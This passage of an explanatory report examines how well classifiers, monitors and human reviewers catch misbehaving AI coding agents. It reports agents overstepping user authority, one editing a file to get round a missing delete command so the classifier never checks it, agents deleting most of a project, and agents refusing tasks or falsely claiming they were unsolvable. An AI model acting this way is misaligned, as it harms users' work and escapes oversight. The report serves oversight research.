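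Auto mode keeps most of these errors away from people. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If 0.4 percent of harmless actions are blocked, an agent would take about 5,000 of them on average to reach 20 false blocks. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if errors were independent, but the classifier may well repeat its mistake when an agent rewords a legitimate command slightly and tries again.

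### A test with harder cases

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues gave auto mode a much harder test in April 2026. They gave a coding agent 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many requests were vague about which items the user meant, and the right items sat next to similar ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 affected items outside the user's authority.

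Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 unauthorised actions, or 81 percent, and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones, or 20 percent. It missed so many partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. For instance, when the usual command for deleting stored objects was missing, the agent edited the file that listed them. Anthropic exempts such edits because users can inspect them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, but some of these files controlled running operations. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32 percent of the legitimate ones.

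Precision in this test was 55 percent (27 of 49 blocks), far above the 2 percent calculated for auto mode at a low base rate. But 56 percent of all the actions were unauthorised, so blocking actions at random would have been about as precise. Results differed between tasks, however. When the agent was cancelling jobs, the classifier blocked 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and only 6 of 57 legitimate ones.

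The test also shows the threshold trade-off. When requests involved higher-risk systems, such as those serving live customers, the classifier caught 25 percent of unauthorised actions, compared with 12 percent for lower-risk systems. But it also blocked 35 percent of legitimate actions, compared with 9 percent for lower-risk systems.

The 81 percent is compatible with Anthropic's 17 percent, as Ji and colleagues emphasise, because the two figures come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic's came from ordinary sessions in which an agent had overstepped by accident, while the 128 requests were designed to probe the boundary of what the user had allowed. The test covered one agent model, with simulated tools and a single run per request. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings. In later tests with artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, an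 AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, though Anthropic warns that this is not an estimate for real traffic either. A company whose agents often face ambiguous requests should expect a miss rate above 17 percent, and can measure it only by testing its own cases.

### What a small queue can show

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents seems to have avoided large numbers of false alarms. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the monitor had raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or about seven a day, which a small team can read with care. The monitor covered tens of millions of runs. If that means at least 20 million, it flagged no more than about one run in 20,000 as moderate severity. According to IT Brief UK, no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as sustained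 scheming.

A small queue helps reviewers, but you can learn almost nothing from any set of flagged traces about the misconduct a monitor missed. Two very different monitors could produce the same queue, as in this invented example with 20 million runs.

| | Sensitive monitor, few problems | Insensitive monitor, many problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 400 | 7,200 |
| Caught | 360 (90%) | 360 (5%) |
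| Missed | 40 | 6,840 |
| False alerts | 640 | 640 |
| Alerts in the queue | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Reviewers could distinguish the two cases only by sampling unflagged runs. In the second case, about one unflagged run in 2,900 is bad, so a random sample of about 8,800 would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one bad run.

OpenAI does offer one outside check on its monitor. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent by the rule of three, and that limit would apply only to the kind of incident that employees notice. These tend to be conspicuous incidents, which a monitor would also find most easily. Employees overlooked some of the incidents that the monitor found, and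 both may have missed others.

The staff tests that caused many of the alerts could provide better evidence if OpenAI compared how many provocations staff attempted with how many the monitor caught. The resulting detection rate would still apply only to the kinds of misconduct the testers had thought of.

### Who decides what counts as false

Alerts from staff tests are also hard to classify as true or false. The monitor correctly recognised what the agent did, but the reviewer had no incident to deal with. Such alerts lower the monitor's precision only if the company is counting real incidents rather than all bad behaviour.

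Refusals raise the same difficulty. Pramod and colleagues included traces in which a user leads up to a harmful request and the agent declines it. Most of their AI monitors flagged 28 to 48 percent of these traces, even when told to judge the agent's actions. The researchers count these flags as false because the agent did nothing harmful, but a security team looking for malicious users might want to see them all.

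Alerts on harmful traces can also come at the wrong time. In the split-up tasks, the best monitor raised its first alert after the agent's first harmful step but before the harm was complete in only half of the harmful traces. Most of the badly timed alerts came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A reviewer who opened one of these early alerts immediately might see nothing wrong and dismiss it, even though the same trace would look plainly harmful an hour later.

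Whoever writes the monitor's rules settles many of these questions in advance. Auto mode has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions, and exceptions for actions that technically break a rule but are benign, such as installing software that the project already lists as required. By default it trusts only the code repository in use, so it may treat an upload to the company's own storage as a possible leak until someone adds that storage to the settings. Anthropic lets customers change all of these lists, so two companies can correctly give the same action different labels.

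Reviewers disagree even when the rules are fixed. Ji and colleagues had an AI model label the actions in their test and asked a person to check 50 of them. The two disagreed on six, in some cases over whether editing a file instead of using the proper command made an otherwise authorised action unsafe. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that automated judges agreed with people less often on how an agent had worked than on whether it had succeeded, and attributed this to process being more subjective to judge. Such disagreement can greatly change a monitor's measured precision. Turan's simulated reviewers considered between 45 and 87 of the same 125 actions safe, so a monitor that flagged all 125 would have a precision of 64 percent according to the most cautious reviewer and 30 percent according to the most lenient.

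Companies can reduce the confusion by recording three things about each alert: whether the agent did what the alert describes, whether it had permission, and whether anyone needed to respond. A single "false positive" button merges them. Busy reviewers may also use it to dismiss alerts they didn't have time to pursue, and if engineers then adjust the monitor to avoid such alerts, it will miss real problems. In the finance-folder example, a monitor might well have flagged the deletion of 140 files. A reviewer would have seen that the manager had asked for it and that no program was using the files, and would probably have recorded a false alarm. The company would go on counting a correct alert as a mistake unless someone changed the label when the accounting program failed in December.

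## What repeated false alarms do to a reviewer's attention

Someone who has dismissed eleven false alerts in a row will probably give the twelfth less attention than the first. This is usually called alert fatigue, a decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them false or trivial. The term doesn't specify a cause, but psychologists have studied at least four mechanisms that could contribute.

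| Mechanism | What changes | What brings it on | How it might look in trace review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People respond less to a familiar signal | Repetition without consequences | A developer clicks "approve" before reading the command |
| Vigilance decrement | People detect fewer signals as a watch goes on | Time spent on a monotonous watch | Someone following a live log overlooks a deletion in the second hour |
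| Prevalence effect | People want more evidence before reporting a problem, and stop looking sooner | Rarity of real problems | A reviewer skims a trace, sees nothing and closes it |
| Automation bias | People accept a machine's verdict without checking it | An aid that is usually right | A reviewer passes a trace because the monitor raised no alert |

Habituation is a simple form of learning in which people and animals stop responding to something that keeps recurring without consequence. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell looked for it by showing 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. They had presumably learned the habit from years of real licence agreements, so a new reviewer of permission prompts may already be habituated.

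The classic study of vigilance is Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948 after work on why wartime radar operators missed faint signals. Observers watched a pointer that moved one small step every second and made a double jump about 12 times in half an hour. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and about 26 percent in the second. They could not look again at a jump they had missed, whereas a reviewer can reread a trace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes vigilance experiments, which use fleeting signals, from medical screening, where experts can study an image for as long as they like. Mackworth's result therefore applies best to people who watch an agent live.

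Automation bias involves trusting a machine too much. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They overlooked events that the aid failed to report and sometimes followed its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of such studies attributes the errors mainly to busy people paying less attention to the raw information when a machine is also monitoring it. A monitor that raises many false alarms could lead reviewers to dismiss its alerts but still assume that anything it doesn't flag is safe.

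### Why people miss rare problems

The prevalence effect matters most for trace review because serious misconduct is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people whether cluttered images of overlapping objects contained a tool. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. They also decided much faster that there was no tool when tools were rare.

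The same effect occurs among experts in their daily work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload, spreading them over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in ordinary work and 12 percent of the same cancers in the later session. The difficulty of the cases can't explain the gap, though the radiologists may also have read more carefully in the later session because they knew they were in a study.

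A particular kind of problem can be much rarer than problems in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A trace reviewer might see minor overreach every day but an agent that tampers with its own log only once in a career. Daily practice with minor cases may not help the reviewer much in spotting the serious one.

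People miss rare targets mainly because they become more reluctant to report them, not because they become worse at seeing them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, sensitivity (*d′*), which measures how well a person can tell targets from harmless items, hardly changed (g = 0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The criterion (*c*), which is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target, became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

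In the standard model, the two quantities determine the detection and false-positive rates:

detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-positive rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5 and a neutral criterion of 0 catches 89 percent of bad traces and wrongly reports 11 percent of harmless ones. If the criterion rises to 0.75, the reviewer catches only 69 percent of bad traces but wrongly reports only 2 percent of harmless ones. Misses almost triple, although the reviewer can distinguish good traces from bad ones as well as before. A manager who tracked only false reports would think the reviewer had improved.

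Feedback strengthens the effect. When people learned after every item whether they had been right, the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more than it did without feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that each confirmation that an item was harmless reinforces the expectation that the next one will be too. Permission prompts may provide similar feedback, since a developer who approves a command and sees no damage appears to have been right. Reviewers who read old traces often get no feedback. In some classification experiments, people without feedback instead counted more things as targets when targets became rare. A reviewer who sees few serious cases might therefore start reporting trivial ones, especially for a vague category such as overreach.

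These findings carry over to traces only by analogy. The participants searched images, whereas a trace is mostly text, and recognising a bad step may take outside knowledge. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2 to 5 percent of images, far more often than serious misconduct appears in traces. Small studies also reported larger shifts than big ones, and journals tend to publish striking results, so the average shift may be too high.

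Rarity also makes people stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many missed rare targets to searches in which the person never looked at the target before answering. A trace reviewer would make the equivalent error by closing a long trace without scrolling to the step that went wrong. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were overly quick responses, which people caught when they could change their last answer. A reviewer of finished traces can be given that chance, but a developer who approves a deletion usually can't take it back, because the agent carries it out immediately.

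### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

People most often review agents through permission prompts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask users to approve actions during a run. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on how people respond to permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the auto mode classifier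 on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
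| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is 76 percentage points more than the testers stopped alone, and about half a point more than the classifier stopped alone. A second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers refused only 5 percent of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. Some of the 116 may have been harder for both people and software to recognize as dangerous.

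These figures do not show how much human review would add if reviewers saw only the actions that a classifier flagged as doubtful. Those reviewers would see fewer prompts and a higher share of real problems, and both might make them more careful.

### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline looks like habituation, and it accounts for only a small part of the misses. If testers had kept up their early performance, their overall refusal rate would have risen only from 13.6 to about 17 percent. Most of the misses must have other causes, such as habits from earlier work, low motivation or an inability to recognise the danger.

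Even the decline from 17 to 5 percent may not be due to fatigue. People who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. Suppose careful testers catch 40 percent of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 4 percent, however many prompts they have seen. If careful testers are 36 percent of those who get a dangerous command early and 3 percent of those who get it late, the detection rate falls from 17 to 5 percent even though nobody's attention has changed. Choosing the position of the dangerous prompt at random and keeping all sessions equally long would rule this out. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether the vendor did either.

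The testers also had little reason to care. They worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and perhaps wanted to finish quickly. Someone who approves the same command on a company's live servers might lose a week's work or a job. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual, which would make 13.6 percent an overestimate. Nobody can tell from this experiment which influence was stronger.

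Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default in its coding product. The same article reports that business customers who adopted the feature completed about 25 percent more pull requests. It does not give the number of different dangerous commands or the share of harmless prompts that the testers refused. If the study used only a few commands, the 89 percent could depend on a handful of classifier decisions. The classifier did much worse in the test described earlier, which was full of ambiguous requests, letting through 81 percent of unauthorised actions.

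None of these weaknesses is likely to reverse the comparison for clearly dangerous commands. Even if real developers were three times as attentive as the testers, they would catch only about 41 percent. The exact size of the gap and the reason for it are much less certain.

### Approval in ordinary use

Anthropic's usage data come from people doing their own work. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93 percent Anthropic previously reported, although the two figures may not cover the same users or products. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. Anthropic takes the contrast as evidence that people examine plans more carefully than individual commands.

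That is plausible, but the two rates measure different decisions. A user may reject a plan just to ask for a better one, and a plan can be wrong in many harmless ways. Commands mostly carry out a task the user has already requested, so users would reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care.

Settings are better evidence that people want to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run code in a general-purpose programming language, which can do almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A user may make such a choice with full attention and then never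 see the command that causes damage.

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

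These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in either mode. Suppose both modes have the same number of sessions, but the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The reported percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. If the systems instead flag both modes equally often, auto mode is much safer. Users may also choose different modes for different kinds of work. The data do show that serious harm gets past manual approval.

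### When approving nearly everything is reasonable

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of commands. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent, which at that rate would be 30 times as many as necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Judging the reviewers requires knowing whether the commands they reject include the dangerous ones, which the approval rate doesn't show.

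Skipping the reading can even be sensible. If careful reading takes 20 seconds per prompt and one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer reads for about 56 hours per dangerous command. A developer who recognises only half of the dangerous commands reads for about 111 hours for each one stopped. That would be a poor use of time if a backup could reverse the damage in an hour.

But the argument has a limit, because consequences matter as well as rarity. A reviewer who wants to minimise losses should refuse an action when:

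p × H > (1 − p) × R

Here *p* is the chance that this action is harmful, given what the prompt shows, *H* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and *R* is the loss from refusing a harmless one. If a needless refusal wastes one minute and the harm would take ten minutes to repair, the reviewer should refuse when *p* is above one in 11. If the action could destroy 1,000 hours of work, the threshold drops to about one in 60,000. The chance of harm from a command that clearly deletes a production database is far above that threshold, however many safe commands came before it.

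A reasonable reviewer with limited time would skim routine prompts and examine dangerous ones closely. Many developers say they do this, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that should have stood out. Their behaviour makes sense if they were weighing their own losses, because a wrong approval did them no harm. The same problem can arise in a company where reviewers are held responsible for delays but incidents harm other people.

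### Reviewers with few prompts

Two smaller experiments used so few prompts that fatigue can't explain much of their results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. The study took about 11 minutes.

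One group had to approve or deny every action. They approved the necessary actions 94 percent of the time and the seven that overstepped 40 percent of the time. One of those seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. They may have considered it helpful, even though nobody had asked for it. Without that call, the approval rate for actions that overstepped was 32 percent.

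For a second group, an AI model approved eight necessary actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overstepped. If the number of prompts were the main problem, these participants should have been stricter than the first group. They averaged about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 in the first group, but still approved 46 percent of the actions that overstepped. Their prompts were harder on average, which could explain the extra time.

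A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working. They then approved 67 percent of the overreach they saw. People clicked "approve" for most of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and only 15 ran automatically. The comparison with the other groups is not exact, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it.

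The second experiment varied how much reviewers could see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked fine, so the prompt alone gave no reason to refuse.

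| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

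Volunteers who saw the full log made far fewer unsafe approvals than those who saw a short description, which suggests that much of what looks like inattention at a permission prompt is a lack of information. They also took more than twice as long and reported a heavier workload. The rearranged log may have helped further, but the interval for that difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

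The result limits what we can conclude about trace review from Anthropic's study. A person who approves a dangerous command from a one-line prompt might recognise the problem in a full trace, but a reviewer with hundreds of traces would have to spend those additional seconds on every one, or many minutes if the run is long. The researchers also caution that half of their requests were unsafe, and they expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

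Across the three experiments, people approved the highest share of bad requests where such requests were rarest. Anthropic's testers saw one per session and approved 86 percent of them. The volunteers with short descriptions saw six in 12 and approved 55 percent, and Yan's first group saw seven in 18 and approved 40 percent. The prevalence effect would predict a large gap between the first figure and the other two, but the comparison is only weak support for it because the participants, tasks and definitions of a bad request also differed.

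### What developers report about themselves

*Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default, and 47.7 percent believed they read requests carefully. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so careless approval is probably more common than reported.

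The interviews suggest several reasons why people stop reading, none of which requires them to be bored or tired. One participant worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests, which fits habituation. The same person said there was no way to go through all of the requests, which is a workload problem. Another participant said that, because of a deadline, they delivered code in three hours without reading any of it.

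Respondents also said they were selective. About 77 percent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. If these accounts are accurate, developers at work should do better than Anthropic's testers when a prompt is plainly dangerous. The survey can't confirm this because nobody observed the respondents' decisions.

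*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. They comprise 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Failures of user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports, or 36 percent. Eighty of these involved automatic approval, often because users had switched to a mode that runs everything without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information.

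Even an attentive reader would misjudge some of those prompts. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Other prompts show a dense line of shell commands and offer a button that approves all future commands of the same type. In another case, a user turned off delete protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

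The 36 percent is not a failure rate, because Zhong and colleagues collected only reports of problems. Nobody knows how many dangerous actions users stopped or how many safe ones they approved. People are also more likely to report spectacular losses. Auto-approval was a more common factor than poor prompts in these reports, but users may have turned it on because the prompts were frequent and uninformative.

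### Browser warnings, security centres and hospitals

How often people ignore a warning seems to depend heavily on its design and subject. Wang and colleagues state that users click through more than 90 percent of browser warnings about insecure connections, but Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of over 25 million warnings found lower and much more varied rates. Users continued past 70 percent of Chrome's connection warnings but only about a third of Firefox's. They continued past no more than a quarter of either browser's malware and phishing warnings.

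Analysts in security operations centres monitor a company's systems for attacks. *99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study of these analysts by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, takes its title from an estimate of how many alarms are false. The analysts said that many of these false alarms were benign triggers, in which the software had correctly detected unusual activity that turned out to be legitimate. Agents will cause many such alerts when they do authorised but uncommon work. An analyst must investigate each one to learn that it is harmless, so better detection software alone would not remove the workload.

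Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact. In the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in 2006, doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these warnings. Many overrides are correct, for instance when a patient has already taken the two drugs together safely. As with Claude Code's approval rate, we can't tell from the percentage alone whether people used good judgement or weren't paying attention.

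A 2017 study of alerts to 112 primary-care clinicians, by Ancker and colleagues, can help to separate the effect of repetition from that of workload. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient. The researchers found no evidence that overall workload alone had an effect, or that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert.

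These results suggest that the number of alerts at one time, and especially repeated alerts, played a larger role than general tiredness. They do not prove that clinicians had stopped reading the alerts. A doctor who declines a reminder at one visit may have a good reason that still applies when the reminder reappears at the next. Likewise, a reviewer who instantly dismisses the tenth alert about uploads to the same company server may have stopped paying attention, or may have investigated the first alert properly and remembered the answer.

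## Having an AI model read the traces first

People can read only a small share of an organisation's traces, and repeated false alarms may make them read even those less carefully. Researchers and companies therefore have AI models read traces first. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this practice log mining.

A model can do three jobs for a reviewer. It can score each trace, such as by deciding whether the agent refused its task. It can identify the step where a failed run went wrong. It can also group or summarise thousands of traces so that a person can choose which ones to open. In the finance-folder example, a scoring model would mark the run as suspicious or not, a locating model should point to step 4, and a grouping model would probably put the run with other bulk deletions. The tools in this section mostly work on finished traces, unlike the classifier in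 Claude Code, which scores single actions before they run.

### Building a scanner in seven steps

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, work through one example of scoring. They had tested agents on cybersecurity exercises, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and the agents had done worse than expected. The team built a scanner, meaning an automated reader that looks for one pattern, as follows:

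1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether the low scores reflected the agents' ability.
2. Prepare the traces. They removed incomplete runs and were left with 1,247 traces from four models.
3. Read some of them. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had declined to take key steps or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others.
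4. Narrow the question. "Are the scores valid?" became "Did the agent refuse?"
5. Write the scanner. An AI model read each whole trace and chose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. In early trials it sometimes carried on with the exercise instead of grading it, so the team clarified its instructions.
6. Validate it. The team compared the scanner's labels with a researcher's labels on 400 samples.
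7. Use the results. The team could then count refusals by model or rerun the affected exercises.

The scanner's F1 score for detecting a refusal was 0.998, where 1 is perfect:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

The scanner chose the correct label out of four 99 percent of the time. But when the researchers looked through the results, they noticed that some agents had given up and claimed that the exercise was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal. A high score shows that a scanner agrees with the labels, but the labels can rest on an incomplete definition.

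The team then tested the revised scanner on the same samples that had prompted the revision, which could overstate its accuracy. A new set would be a fairer test. Only one researcher labelled the samples. Dubois and colleagues consider this acceptable for refusals because identifying a refusal is fairly objective, but they recommend several raters who can't see the scanner's answers for judgements such as harmfulness.

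### What 6,390 test transcripts contained

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute examined a larger collection of cybersecurity tests. Nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 240 words a minute would need about 4,400 hours to read them all.

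The researchers first read some failed attempts at ten tasks. They then used software to measure every transcript's length, message types and tool use. Finally, they searched for set phrases and had an AI model, GPT-4.1, check a subset of transcripts for outright refusals, cases where the agent gradually stopped trying, and odd behaviour such as emotional language.

The most serious problem involved a model labeled B4 in the study. About 30 percent of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95 percent of its messages in these were refusals. It usually entered the refusals through the answer-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B4's score was therefore weak evidence of whether it could have solved those tasks. Three other models claimed that a task was impossible or asked the user for help in 20 to 60 percent of their messages on the unsolved tasks that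 GPT-4.1 checked.

People had noticed B4's refusals while reading, and a chart of transcript lengths and a phrase search were enough to confirm them. GPT-4.1 was more useful for finding the gradual loss of effort, which agents expressed in many ways. The researchers only spot-checked its answers and acknowledge that a statistical check would have been better. GPT-4.1 was also given only the agent's visible messages, one at a time, so it could not have caught an agent that wrote something innocent and then ran a harmful command.

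Checking 90 long transcripts cost about £30 per question, or about 33 pence per transcript. Asking one question about all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 at that rate, but probably less in practice because many were shorter.

### Finding faulty tests of customer-service agents

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or fail result cannot show whether an agent solved a task properly, cheated or failed because the test was broken. Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, which has 50 tasks in which an agent must follow an airline's policy while helping a simulated customer. They examined runs by 13 models.

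The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then gave two AI models the transcripts, the airline's policy and the answer key, and asked whether each failure was the agent's fault. After checking every task by hand, the researchers concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty. Nine had answers that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

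The benchmark's main measure is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Since the faulty tasks made up half the test, agents must have averaged about 1.6 percent on them.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their list of faulty tasks with lists from the two AI models and from an Amazon team that had checked the same benchmark.

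| Checker | Tasks flagged | Also on the researchers' list | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |

The models missed fewer faulty tasks than the Amazon team but raised more false alarms, some of which may have been correct. Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 tasks on Amazon's list, including four that Kirgis and colleagues had considered sound. If a task counts as faulty when either human team thought so, Sonnet's precision rises from 73 to 85 percent. The detection rates may be too high, however, because the researchers already had the models' results when they checked the tasks by hand, which could have influenced them.

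### Finding the step that went wrong

Locating an error is harder than detecting a refusal. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark of 184 failures by teams of cooperating agents, called Who&When. They define the decisive error like this:

decisive error = the earliest step whose correction would turn the failed run into a success

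In the finance folder, either correcting the assumption at step 4 or cancelling the deletion at step 6 would have saved the rate table. Step 4 is the decisive error because it came first.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, in which a model has to find each error in a trace and assign it to the right category. The benchmark contains 148 traces of web research and software repair, in which people marked 841 errors.

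| Benchmark | What the model had to get right | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Which agent was responsible | 53.5% |
| Who&When | The exact step | 14.2% |
| TRAIL, web research | Location and category of the error | 18.3% |
| TRAIL, software repair | Location and category of the error | 5.0% |

Long traces were a major obstacle. In Who&When, accuracy at identifying the exact step at fault fell to nearly zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. Three of the eight models tested on TRAIL could not process the full software traces, which averaged over 600,000 tokens.

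Knowing roughly where an error occurred can still help a reviewer. On the hand-built system in Who&When, a model that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the error in 43 percent of cases. In those cases, a person would have had to read at most 11 steps to find it. The methods also worked better across many failures than on single ones. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried identified the agent that caused the most failures, which would help a developer decide what to fix first.

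These scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, because they come from models such as GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the same two measures as Who&When and notes that a model can name the right agent but the wrong step. The best recent result is for sorting failures into categories without locating them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the strongest of four automated judges scored 0.76 for agreement with human labels. Turan's three simulated reviewers scored 0.52 on the same scale.

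### How reliable the human labels are

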